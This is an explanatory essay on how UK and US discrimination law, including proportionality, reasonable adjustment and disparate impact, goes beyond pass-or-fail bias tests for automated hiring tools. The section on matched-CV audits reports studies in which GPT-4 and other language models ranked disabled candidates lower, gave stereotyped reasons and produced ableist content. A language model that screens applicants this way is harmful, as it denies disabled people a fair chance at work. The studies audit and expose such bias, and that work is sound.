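# Proportionality and Reasonable Accommodation: Why Discrimination Law Does Not Reduce to a Pass-or-Fail Bias Test

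## Bias tests and the two statutes

Discrimination law limits how employers, landlords, schools, shops and public bodies may choose between people. Many now use software to help them choose, especially in hiring, and the usual way to check that software is a bias test, which uses its outputs and people's group labels to calculate a pass or fail result. A court hearing a discrimination claim has more to decide. In Britain, an employer whose hiring test puts a group at a disadvantage can defend the test by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, a standard lawyers call proportionality. In both Britain and the United States, the employer may also have to change the test for an individual disabled applicant, up to the limit of what is reasonable. Such a change is called a reasonable adjustment in Britain and a reasonable accommodation in the United States.

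### Classifiers, scores and cut-offs

A classifier is a procedure that puts each case into one of a set of categories. For example, a recruitment tool might mark every applicant "invite" or "reject". Developers build most modern classifiers by machine learning. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method. The developer collects past cases, each with some inputs (say, an applicant's qualifications and test answers) and a known outcome (say, whether that person later did the job well). A training algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for the one whose predictions come closest, on average, to the known outcomes. The employer applies that rule to new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

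Because the algorithm minimises average error, it can find a rule that does well overall and badly for a small group. Kirat and colleagues reproduce a synthetic example in which a rule trained in the standard way correctly classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. When the developers minimised the error of the worse-served group instead, the figures became 83% and 82%.

Many classifiers first score applicants by predicted suitability. Someone then picks a cut-off, the lowest score that counts as a pass. If three applicants score 55, 62 and 71, a cut-off of 60 passes two of them and a cut-off of 70 passes one. An ordinary online test with a pass mark works the same way, with or without machine learning.

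### How a bias test reaches its result

A tester needs to know what the tool decided about each person and which group the person belongs to. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) fills in the details of a city law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. It defines a group's selection rate as the share of its members whom the tool moves forward. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%.

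The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In one of the notice's worked examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. For tools that give scores and select nobody, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, takes the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share.

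New York requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no pass mark, so a tester who wants a pass-or-fail result has to add a threshold. The best known is the four-fifths rule, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 1978). The EEOC now plans to withdraw the rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under this rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a difference in selection that the employer then has to justify. Suppose, as Kirat and colleagues do, that a company hires 50% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants. The women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 50, or 0.4, so the company fails the check.

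A stricter test requires equal selection rates, or an impact ratio of about 1. Computer scientists call this group fairness or statistical parity. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, gives the example of a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, and a shortlist of 20. The shortlist includes 2% of all applicants, so equal selection rates require it to include one of the 50 disabled applicants.

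A different test, equal error rates, requires the tool to make mistakes equally often in each group. Both kinds of mistake count, rejecting someone who could do the job and passing someone who could not. In this small example with made-up figures, the two groups have the same selection rate but very different error rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 40 |
| Able to do the job | 100 | 20 |
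| Able, and passed | 90 | 14 |
| Not able, but passed | 10 | 6 |
| Selection rate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Able applicants rejected | 10 of 100 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Unable applicants passed | 10 of 100 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The impact ratio here is 1.0, yet an able member of group B is three times as likely to be wrongly denied the job. Trewin describes a well-known real case in which journalists compared the predictions of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, with later crimes. They found that it was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black people than for white people.

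To compare error rates, a tester must know who could do the job, and employers rarely know that about the people they rejected. A deeper difficulty is that, as Kirat and colleagues report, researchers have proved the most widely used fairness criteria incompatible with one another. So a tool can pass one bias test and fail another on the same data, and somebody has to choose which test counts.

### Two senses of "binary"

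People who call bias tests "binary" may be complaining that the tests have only two results, pass and fail, or that they sort people into only two groups, such as disabled and not disabled. A test can be binary in one sense but not the other. New York's audit is binary in neither sense. The auditor calculates ratios for seven racial and ethnic categories, and again for combinations of these with sex, but does not decide whether the tool passes. Applying the four-fifths rule to those seven categories would produce a test with two results and many groups. A researcher who reports only how much less often disabled applicants pass than others is comparing two groups without reaching a verdict.

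The two complaints also call for different remedies. A pass-or-fail test does not take account of the reasons behind a gap, and adding more groups does not fix that. Sorting people into two groups is especially harmful for disability. Trewin points out that disabilities differ in kind and severity and often change over time, so a test on all disabled applicants together may hide discrimination against a few of them, such as those who use assistive technology. Parliament allowed for this in section 6 of the *Equality Act 2010*, under which people share the characteristic of disability only if they have the same disability.

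### The Equality Act 2010

The Act is the main British discrimination statute. It covers nine protected characteristics, the traits on which the law forbids discrimination: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, list the areas of life it applies to: services and public functions, premises, work, education and associations. It binds private companies as well as public authorities, but only in those areas, so someone who holds a private dinner party at home need not provide a wheelchair ramp.

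Public authorities must also pay due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. But enforcement depends largely on the people who suffer discrimination, who have to bring a claim in a court or tribunal and risk the costs. Binns and Kirkham see this as the main reason why organisations often do not fully follow the Act.

Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as when a recruiter sets a higher cut-off for women than for men. Good intentions are no defence. The Act allows an employer to justify direct age discrimination, but normally not other kinds. Under section 13, treating disabled people more favourably does not in itself discriminate against people who are not disabled. An employer can therefore give a disabled applicant extra time, but giving extra time only to women would expose it to a claim from men.

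Indirect discrimination begins with a rule that applies to everyone. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) describe it as a policy, the same for everybody, whose effect particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. The Act's own phrase for such a rule is a "provision, criterion or practice", or PCP, and having to pass an automated test is one. Under section 19, a claim succeeds if four things are true:

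- the employer applies, or would apply, the PCP to people who do not share the claimant's characteristic;
- the PCP puts people who do share it at a particular disadvantage;
- it puts the claimant at that disadvantage;
- the employer cannot show that the PCP is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Claimants may use statistics to prove the disadvantage but do not have to, and they need not explain why it arises. Binns and Kirkham cite the Supreme Court's judgment in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) on this point and consider it especially relevant to AI systems. Even the developer of a trained classifier may be unable to say why one group scores lower. Since January 2024, people who lack the characteristic can also claim if the same PCP puts them at substantively the same disadvantage.

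The American counterpart is disparate impact, which grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a law covering traits such as race and sex. An employer may not use a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group unless business necessity justifies it. According to Kirat and colleagues, British politicians learned of the idea on a visit to the United States and put it into the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975. The two doctrines have since developed different tests. American claimants must identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. Kirat and colleagues find the burden of proof lighter in European Union law, from which much of the British law on the subject derives.

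In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact under Title VII is unconstitutional. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders reply that Supreme Court decisions allow the provisions to be enforced as written.

### The Americans with Disabilities Act

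The *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended* (ADA) prohibits discrimination on only one ground, disability. A person has a disability if an impairment substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, hearing, reading or concentrating. The definition also covers people with a record of such an impairment and people whom an employer treats as having one.

Title I of the ADA covers employment and binds employment agencies, unions and private employers with 15 or more employees. Title II binds state and local government. An employer also discriminates if it takes part in a contract, for instance with an employment agency, that has the effect of discriminating against its own disabled applicants. Title I protects people who are "qualified", meaning able to perform the essential functions of the job with or without a reasonable accommodation. A person who alleges discrimination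 can sue, and so can the EEOC or the Attorney General.

The most important provision for judging a classifier is in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination* section, number 12112. It makes a test that screens out disabled people, or tends to, unlawful unless the employer can show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rule protects "an individual with a disability" as well as classes of disabled people, so screening out a single applicant can be enough, with no comparison of pass rates. The same section bars employers from asking applicants about disability before making an offer, so many American employers lack the group labels that a bias test on disability would need.

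### Four duties beyond the comparison of groups

Under the Equality Act, an employer justifies a disadvantage by showing that it results from pursuing a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Section 15 defines discrimination arising from disability as unfavourable treatment because of something that follows from a person's disability, unless the employer can justify it. The duty of reasonable adjustment, in section 20, requires an employer to take reasonable steps to remove a substantial disadvantage that a disabled person faces. Under the ADA, an employer must provide a reasonable accommodation for a qualified person's known limitations unless it can show undue hardship, which means significant difficulty or expense.

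The last three can all depend on one person's circumstances. An applicant who loses marks because of a tremor may have a claim under any of them, even if disabled applicants as a whole pass as often as everyone else.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of them disabled, apply to one employer and take an online test. The applicant numbers are Trewin's, but the results are invented. The employer advances everyone who reaches the cut-off.

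| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| Not disabled | 950 | 190 | 20% |

The EEOC wrote the four-fifths rule for race, sex and ethnic group, so a tester who applies it to disability is extending it beyond the groups it covers. The impact ratio for disabled applicants is 18 divided by 20, or 0.90. That is above 0.8, so the tool passes.

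## Running a bias test and reading the result

In the invented example, the online test passed the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.90. A court would treat that ratio as only one piece of evidence. How much it proves depends on the statute, the size of the groups and how the tester defined them.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Validating a procedure means producing evidence that it predicts or measures something the job requires, for instance that people who score well on a test later do better work. The agencies use the four-fifths rule to decide when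 to ask for that evidence.

The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. Under the EEOC's text, a gap too small to breach the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. In their official questions and answers, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies explain that they intended the rule as a basis for a first inference, not as a legal definition. In their example, an employer hires 3 of 20 male applicants (15%) and 1 of 10 female applicants (10%), a ratio of 0.67, which breaches the rule. But if the employer had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the women's rate would have been twice the men's. The agencies would not demand validation on figures like these alone.

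A tester also has to decide whether to measure the whole selection process or a single stage. Under the Guidelines, agencies normally look at the whole process and examine a single component only in certain circumstances. The Supreme Court took a stricter view of employers in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut gave employees a written promotion test, which 54% of Black candidates and about 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that the overall promotion rate was higher for Black candidates than for white candidates. The Court still let the Black employees who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the overall promotion rate did not help those the test had excluded.

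The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, do not apply directly to disability. Their scope section excludes duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and under the parts of the Rehabilitation Act that forbid disability discrimination. The ADA came twelve years after the Guidelines were first issued, and the EEOC's commentary on its ADA regulations also treats them as inapplicable. So a ratio of 0.90 for disabled applicants does not officially count as a pass.

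### "Particular disadvantage" and *Essop v Home Office*

British law has no counterpart to the four-fifths figure. Section 19 of the Equality Act requires a "particular disadvantage" and leaves the tribunal to decide whether a gap amounts to one. Even the older test, whether a "considerably smaller" proportion of one sex could meet a requirement, set no fixed threshold. In the *Seymour-Smith* litigation, two women challenged a rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. An American agency applying the four-fifths rule would probably not have investigated that gap. In 2000, however, a majority of the House of Lords accepted that the gap, which had lasted for years, was enough to call for a justification. The judges then found that the government had justified the rule.

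The leading modern case concerned a test whose unequal pass rates nobody could explain. Mr Essop, a Home Office immigration officer, had to pass the Core Skills Assessment to be promoted to certain civil service grades. Every candidate took this generic test, whatever the role. He failed it, as did the 48 colleagues who claimed with him, and the UK Supreme Court heard six of the claims as test cases. A report that the Home Office commissioned in 2010 had found lower pass rates among Black and minority ethnic candidates and among older ones. Devereux Chambers' *Indirect discrimination goes back to its roots* gives the minority ethnic pass rate as 40.3% of the white pass rate. Lowenthal (2017), in *Essop v Home Office*, puts the pass rate of candidates over 35 at 37% of the rate for younger ones. These figures are ratios, so if half of the white candidates passed, about a fifth of the minority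 ethnic candidates did. The judgment put the likelihood of either gap arising by chance at 0.1%.

The Home Office argued from the wording of section 19 that the claimants had to prove why their groups did worse. The section requires the rule to put the claimant at "that disadvantage", meaning the same one that the group suffers. The Home Office reasoned that if nobody knows why the group fails, nobody can tell whether Mr Essop failed for the same reason. The employment judge and the Court of Appeal agreed. On that reading, anyone challenging an opaque test would have had to explain a pattern that the employer itself could not.

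In 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, pointed out that no definition of indirect discrimination had ever expressly required an explanation. Direct discrimination requires a link between the treatment and the protected characteristic, while indirect discrimination requires one between the employer's rule and the disadvantage. The disadvantage can have many causes. Women may find a height requirement harder to meet for biological reasons, and a requirement to work full time harder for social ones. Acworth (2017), in *Essop & Ors v Home Office*, adds that the reason need not relate to the protected characteristic. According to the UKSC Blog, it also need not be unlawful or within the employer's control, so long as the disadvantage would not have arisen without both the rule and that reason. It also made no difference that some older and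 minority ethnic candidates passed.

An individual claimant must still prove that she suffered the disadvantage herself, which in this case meant failing the test, and that the test caused it. The Court gave examples of people who would lose at this point, such as a candidate who failed because he did not prepare or because he turned up at the wrong time. The employer can use evidence of that kind to defeat a particular claim.

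Under the ruling, an employer cannot defend a classifier by saying that nobody understands it. If the classifier passes 20% of one group and 50% of another, the employer has to justify using it, and the law still allows it to do so. In a case that the Court decided at the same time, Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, challenged a pay scale that rewarded length of service. The Prison Service had begun to employ Muslim chaplains on salaries only in 2002, so they had shorter service and lower pay than Christian chaplains. The Court accepted that this was a disadvantage, but Mr Naeem lost because the tribunal had been entitled to find the pay scale justified.

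No court or tribunal decided whether the Home Office could justify the Core Skills Assessment. The Supreme Court sent the claims back to the employment tribunal, and the parties settled three days into the hearing for more than £1 million, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Essop and others v Home Office*. The chambers celebrated the result, and its account favours the employees. On that account, the test had no correlation with the specific jobs candidates were applying for, and many who failed were already doing the job on temporary promotion with their managers' support. The account adds that the Home Office kept using the test until 2013, although its own diversity data had shown the gap from 2008. A tribunal might have found such facts hard to reconcile with proportionality, but because the case settled, *Essop* is authority only on how to prove a disadvantage.

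### Five applicants who use screen readers

The invented employer's data look different when the 50 disabled applicants are split into smaller groups. Five of them use screen readers, programs that read on-screen text aloud or send it to a braille display, and none of those five passed.

| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Ratio to non-disabled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, uses a screen reader | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
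| Disabled, does not use one | 45 | 9 | 20% | 1.0 |
| All disabled applicants | 50 | 9 | 18% | 0.90 |
| Not disabled | 950 | 190 | 20% | 1.0 |

The other 45 disabled applicants passed at exactly the same rate as people without disabilities. The whole shortfall comes from five people, none of whom passed, but averaging across all fifty disabled applicants reduces it to a difference of two percentage points. The result is also fragile, because if seven disabled applicants had passed instead of nine, the ratio would have been 0.70 and the tool would have failed.

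Five failures among five screen-reader users are not enough on their own to show that the test does not work with screen readers. If each user had the same 20% chance of passing as everybody else, all five would still fail about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328). A result is usually considered statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The probability that every user fails is 5.5% with thirteen users and 4.4% with fourteen, so the employer would need fourteen screen-reader users, all failing, for the result to be significant.

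The required number depends heavily on how selective the test is.

| Overall pass rate | Chance that five applicants in a row fail | Straight failures needed to fall below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 2% | 90% | 149 |

In Trewin's example, 20 of 1,000 applicants are shortlisted, a pass rate of 2%. At that rate, few employers would see enough screen-reader users to prove anything by counting failures. Such a count shows less about a small group as competition for the job increases.

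A non-significant result does not show that the test is free of barriers either. If the test were completely unusable with a screen reader, the five would certainly have failed. If it had no barrier, they would all have failed about a third of the time. Five failures are therefore about three times as likely with an unusable test as with a barrier-free one, which is a reason to look further but not proof of a barrier. The employer could settle the matter in an afternoon by taking the test with a screen reader. It might find a question whose answer choices appear only as unlabelled images, or a timer that runs while the software is still reading out the instructions. Either would explain the five failures better than a calculation could.

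The law allows that kind of evidence, so a tribunal can hear from someone who has tried the test. A claim would also have to use the right group. The Equality Act groups disabled people by their particular disability, so a blind applicant would compare blind people with others, who would include most of the 45 disabled applicants who do not use screen readers.

Dividing the data further increases the risk of false alarms. A tester who checks thirty small groups at the 5% level should expect one or two even if the tool creates no barrier for anyone. Some researchers have tried to refine the comparison by holding relevant factors constant. Conditional demographic disparity, for example, compares groups among applicants with similar qualifications. But each refinement also shrinks the groups, and a group of five people can hardly be divided further.

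### Why disability data are scarce

An employer can carry out this analysis only if it knows who uses a screen reader, and it usually does not. The ADA's ban on asking about disability before an offer is meant to protect applicants, but it also keeps American employers from finding out. British employers can ask more, because section 60 of the Equality Act restricts health questions before an offer but allows them for diversity monitoring and for finding out whether an applicant needs an adjustment to an assessment. Answering is voluntary in practice, and an applicant who fears discrimination has good reason not to disclose. If the people who disclose differ from those who do not, the resulting ratio describes only those who disclosed.

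The main American exception applied to companies with federal contracts, which had to invite applicants to state on a government form, CC-305, whether they were disabled. Applicants could answer yes or no, or decline to answer. The answers could be used to compare disabled and non-disabled applicants, but not to separate the five screen-reader users from the other 45. The Department of Labor has since rescinded the requirement, and contractors had to stop using the form by 21 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*, a series of notes for employers.

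Federal data on race and sex are also shrinking. Since 1966, large companies have reported the race, ethnicity and sex of their workforce to the EEOC every year, by job category. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending these reports and five related ones, and in December its commissioners voted 2–1 to end the requirement for large companies, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The reports could not have supplied the missing figures, because they covered existing workers rather than applicants and did not include disability. But without them, outsiders lose a benchmark that could help them notice problems in a company's hiring.

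Disabled people's circumstances also vary more than the categories on any form can record. A larger sample does not solve this problem, because the tester would still have to decide which differences matter for the test. For example, a speech-recognition interview may cause trouble for people who stammer but not for people who are blind, while an unlabelled image may do the reverse.

### New York City's bias audits

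New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-known attempt to make bias tests compulsory. It requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. Employers must publish the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law does not require any calculation for disability or age.

Adding disability to the list would not have helped the five screen-reader users, who made up 0.5% of the 1,000 applicants. The city's rules allow an auditor to exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios, if the published summary gives the reason and the group's numbers. The rule makes statistical sense because ratios for tiny groups are unstable, but it lets auditors drop the groups whose exclusion an average conceals. The notice to candidates must explain how to request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation,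 though the city law itself does not require the employer to provide an alternative process.

Employers have largely been able to avoid the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and under the city's narrow definition of that phrase, a tool is not covered if its score is one of several factors and does not outweigh the others. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. Eighteen employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and need not publish that decision. They also noted that an employer whose audit shows a poor ratio may prefer to publish nothing and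 risk a fine rather than provide evidence to people who might sue under other laws.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The low number of complaints is unsurprising, since rejected candidates seldom know that software made the decision, and even less often that an audit is missing.

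### Testing language models with matched CVs

When there are too few real applicants to test a screening tool, researchers can use invented ones. In a controlled audit, also called a correspondence study, they send the tool pairs of applications that are identical except for one feature and check whether that feature changes the result. Real people don't have to disclose anything, and researchers can repeat the comparison as often as they like. The method suits large language models, which recruiters use to summarise, score and rank CVs.

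Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), started with one real CV. They made six further versions, one each for disability in general, deafness, blindness, cerebral palsy, autism and depression. Each version added four items that implied the disability: a scholarship, an award, a seat on a panel and membership of a student organisation. They then asked GPT-4 to rank each version against the original for a real research job, ten times for each pair. As the additions were all achievements, a recruiter with no prejudice would have had reason to rank the enhanced CV first every time. GPT-4 ranked it first in about a quarter of the 60 trials. Its explanations included stereotypes, such as the idea that a candidate with depression would be distracted from research.

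The researchers then instructed the model in writing to avoid ableist bias and apply principles of disability justice. The enhanced CVs now came first in 37 of 60 trials. However, the CV that implied depression came first in two of ten trials, no better than before, and the CV that implied autism in three of ten. The average over all six conditions would have looked like a success. The study used one CV, one job and a model that companies have since replaced, so its percentages are weak evidence about the screening tools of 2026. Its design is still useful because an employer can run the same comparison on its own tool.

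An applicant's answer to the voluntary disability question may also put them at a disadvantage. Kamruzzaman and Kim, in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias in LLM-Driven Candidate Selection* (2025), gave language models candidates with the same gender, race, qualifications and experience, who differed only in their answer to that question. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. Employers use these answers as group labels in bias tests, but the answers can cause the disparity if they reach the model. Employers should therefore store them where the screening tool cannot read them.

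Some harm does not appear in selection rates. In *ABLEIST* (2025), Phutane, Jung and colleagues tested six language models on 2,820 hiring scenarios, varying the candidate's disability, gender, nationality and caste. They scored the output on eight measures of harm, including tokenism and treating a disabled person as an inspiration for doing ordinary things. The models produced significantly more harmful content about disabled candidates, and the increase was sharper for those also marginalised by gender or caste. Many of the models the researchers tried as detectors missed this content. The study did not measure whom an employer would have hired, so it would not by itself show the disadvantage that a discrimination claim needs. It does suggest what a recruiter might read just before making a decision.

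All three audits test how a model responds to information about disability, so a tool can pass a matched-CV audit and still be impossible to use with a screen reader. The audits would miss the problem in the invented example, where five people cannot operate the page and the software may have no information about anyone's disability.

### What US federal agencies now do with disparate impact

Until 2025, an American applicant who suspected that a test was biased could hope that the EEOC would investigate. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required all agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes such liability. The order lists Title VII first among its examples. It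 does not list the ADA, but the phrase "all statutes" is broad enough to cover the ADA's screen-out rule where the employer did not intend to discriminate.

The order argues that liability for unequal results practically forces employers to balance their workforce by race, and it describes disparate impact as a nearly insurmountable presumption of guilt. That overstates the law Congress wrote in 1991, which lets employers plead business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can win only by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

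Acting on the order, the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close, by the end of the month, all pending charges that rested solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges*, 2025). A charge is the complaint that a worker files with the agency before going to court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* describes the instruction as covering charges under Title VII and the age discrimination statute, and does not mention the ADA. Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver whose charge the EEOC had dropped, sued the agency. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed her case without deciding whether the policy was lawful, because she had not shown an injury that a court could remedy (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate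 Impact Lawsuit*, 2025).

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave a fuller legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office accepted that Title VII includes disparate impact but read it as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, and drew three limits from that reading.

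- An employer can justify a practice by showing that it is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless the claimant shows otherwise.
- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
- The claimant must also identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer, cost included, and have less impact.

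The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination. The office also objected to the validation rules, counting 34 items that an employer must document if it uses one common type of study. That objection has merit, since a small employer could hardly meet the requirements without a specialist. The office's constitutional argument is more contestable. According to Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the office had relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In their view, the majority in *Ricci* had already reconciled the two halves of Title VII by allowing an employer to act on race only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

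If courts accepted the office's view, an employer whose aptitude test had an impact ratio of 0.4 would have to do very little. In Britain after *Essop*, the same employer would have to prove that the test was proportionate.

The office wrote that the Uniform Guidelines were still in effect in June, but agencies have since begun to dismantle them. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from the federal hiring rules effective 31 July but still requires federal agencies to use job-related tests. The EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, and the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The National Law Review notes that this rule would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The EEOC has also lost some of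 its capacity to run bias tests. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw reports in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that the agency has cut many of its in-house statisticians and withdrawn its 2022 document on AI and the ADA.

Private claimants keep most of their legal rights but lose much of the federal government's help in enforcing them. The June opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026), and judges are free to disagree with it. If the EEOC closes a worker's charge, it sends her a letter giving her 90 days to sue in federal court. She must then find a lawyer and use the lawsuit to obtain the employer's selection data, which an EEOC investigator might once have demanded. State law may offer another route, but the executive order also instructs the Attorney General to look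 for grounds on which federal law could override state disparate-impact rules.

Disability claims are legally more secure than claims about race or sex. The June opinion concerns Title VII and does not discuss the ADA. It sets age claims aside because age is not a "suspect class", the term for traits such as race whose use by the government gets the strictest court review. The Supreme Court declined in *City of Cleburne* (1985) to give intellectual disability that status, so the constitutional objection to counting by race has little force against a rule that protects disabled people. The screen-out rule is also in the text of the ADA, and rescinding the Guidelines, which never covered disability, does not change it. A blind applicant shut out by the invented employer's test could still file a charge and sue, even if she were the only screen-reader user to fail it.

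## Deciding whether a disparity is justified under the Equality Act

If 20% of men and 14% of women pass an employer's online test, the women's impact ratio is 0.70 and the test breaches the four-fifths rule. In Britain the employer may still be acting lawfully, because section 19 of the Equality Act allows a rule that disadvantages women if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a discrimination claim if it has no good reason for the gap.

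The courts have broken the statutory phrase into steps. Lady Hale listed the main ones in the UK Supreme Court's *Akerman-Livingstone v Aster Communities Limited* (2015), a housing case. Her list goes back to *R v Oakes*, a Canadian case of 1986, which the British courts took up by way of the Privy Council. A tribunal judging a hiring test would settle these points in turn:

- which provision, criterion or practice (PCP) the employer applies;
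- what aim the PCP serves, and whether that aim is legitimate;
- whether the PCP is an appropriate means, in the sense that it helps to achieve the aim;
- whether it is reasonably necessary, or whether something less harmful would do;
- whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the disadvantaged group.

### Who has to prove what

The claimant must prove that the PCP disadvantages her group and herself, but since *Essop* she does not have to explain why it does. The employer must then prove that the PCP is justified. Under section 136, if the facts would allow a tribunal to find discrimination in the absence of another explanation, it must do so unless the employer shows that it did not discriminate. An employer that bought its test from a supplier and cannot obtain evidence that the test works will therefore probably lose.

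*Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012) is the leading case on how closely a tribunal examines the employer's reasons. Mr Homer became a legal adviser at the Police National Legal Database in 1995. The job did not then require a law degree, but in 2005 his employer introduced a grading structure that reserved the top grade for people who had one. Mr Homer met every other condition for that grade, but he was in his sixties and due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years. The Supreme Court ruled that the requirement put people aged 60 to 65 at a disadvantage, and sent the case back to the employment tribunal to decide whether the employer could justify it.

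The Court also explained that the tribunal must itself weigh the real needs of the business against the discriminatory effect. It is not enough that a reasonable employer might think the rule justified. In *Akerman-Livingstone*, the Supreme Court held that the county court judge was wrong to treat his task as similar to judicial review, in which a judge checks whether a public body decided lawfully without making the decision afresh. A hiring manager's sincere belief that a test picks good candidates is therefore worth little without evidence.

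### Identifying the rule

A claimant can describe the same test as several different provisions, criteria or practices. She might challenge the requirement to take an automated test, to finish it in 30 minutes, or to score 70. The choice matters because the employer has to justify the particular rule under challenge. An employer that can easily show why it tests applicants may be unable to explain why the cut-off is 70.

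In *Homer*, nobody disputed that the employer's aim of recruiting and retaining good staff was legitimate. But Lady Hale distinguished the degree requirement for new recruits from the one for the top grade. She also distinguished the aim of keeping recent recruits, whom the prospect of promotion might attract, from the aim of keeping existing staff, who had joined under different terms. An argument for one of these rules did not automatically support another.

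### Legitimate aims, and saving money

The European Court of Justice held in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986) that an aim can be legitimate if it meets a real need of the employer's business. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) reports that scholars of EU law consider this requirement usually easy to meet, but finds it less clear whether an aim as broad as increasing profit qualifies. The court has never expressly accepted that aim in a discrimination case, and it has refused to let governments justify discrimination by budget concerns alone.

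Employers often adopt screening software to save money, so the rules on cost matter. The main British authority is *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice*, which the Court of Appeal decided in November 2020. Mr Heskett had been a probation officer since 2006, according to Littleton Chambers' *Justifying austerity not solely a question of cost*. When the government cut public spending, his employer made staff move up the pay scale more slowly. Curtis (2020) calculates in *Cost plus* that he would need 23 years to reach the top of his pay band, whereas older colleagues had needed eight or nine. The policy put younger staff at a disadvantage, but the court upheld the finding that it was justified.

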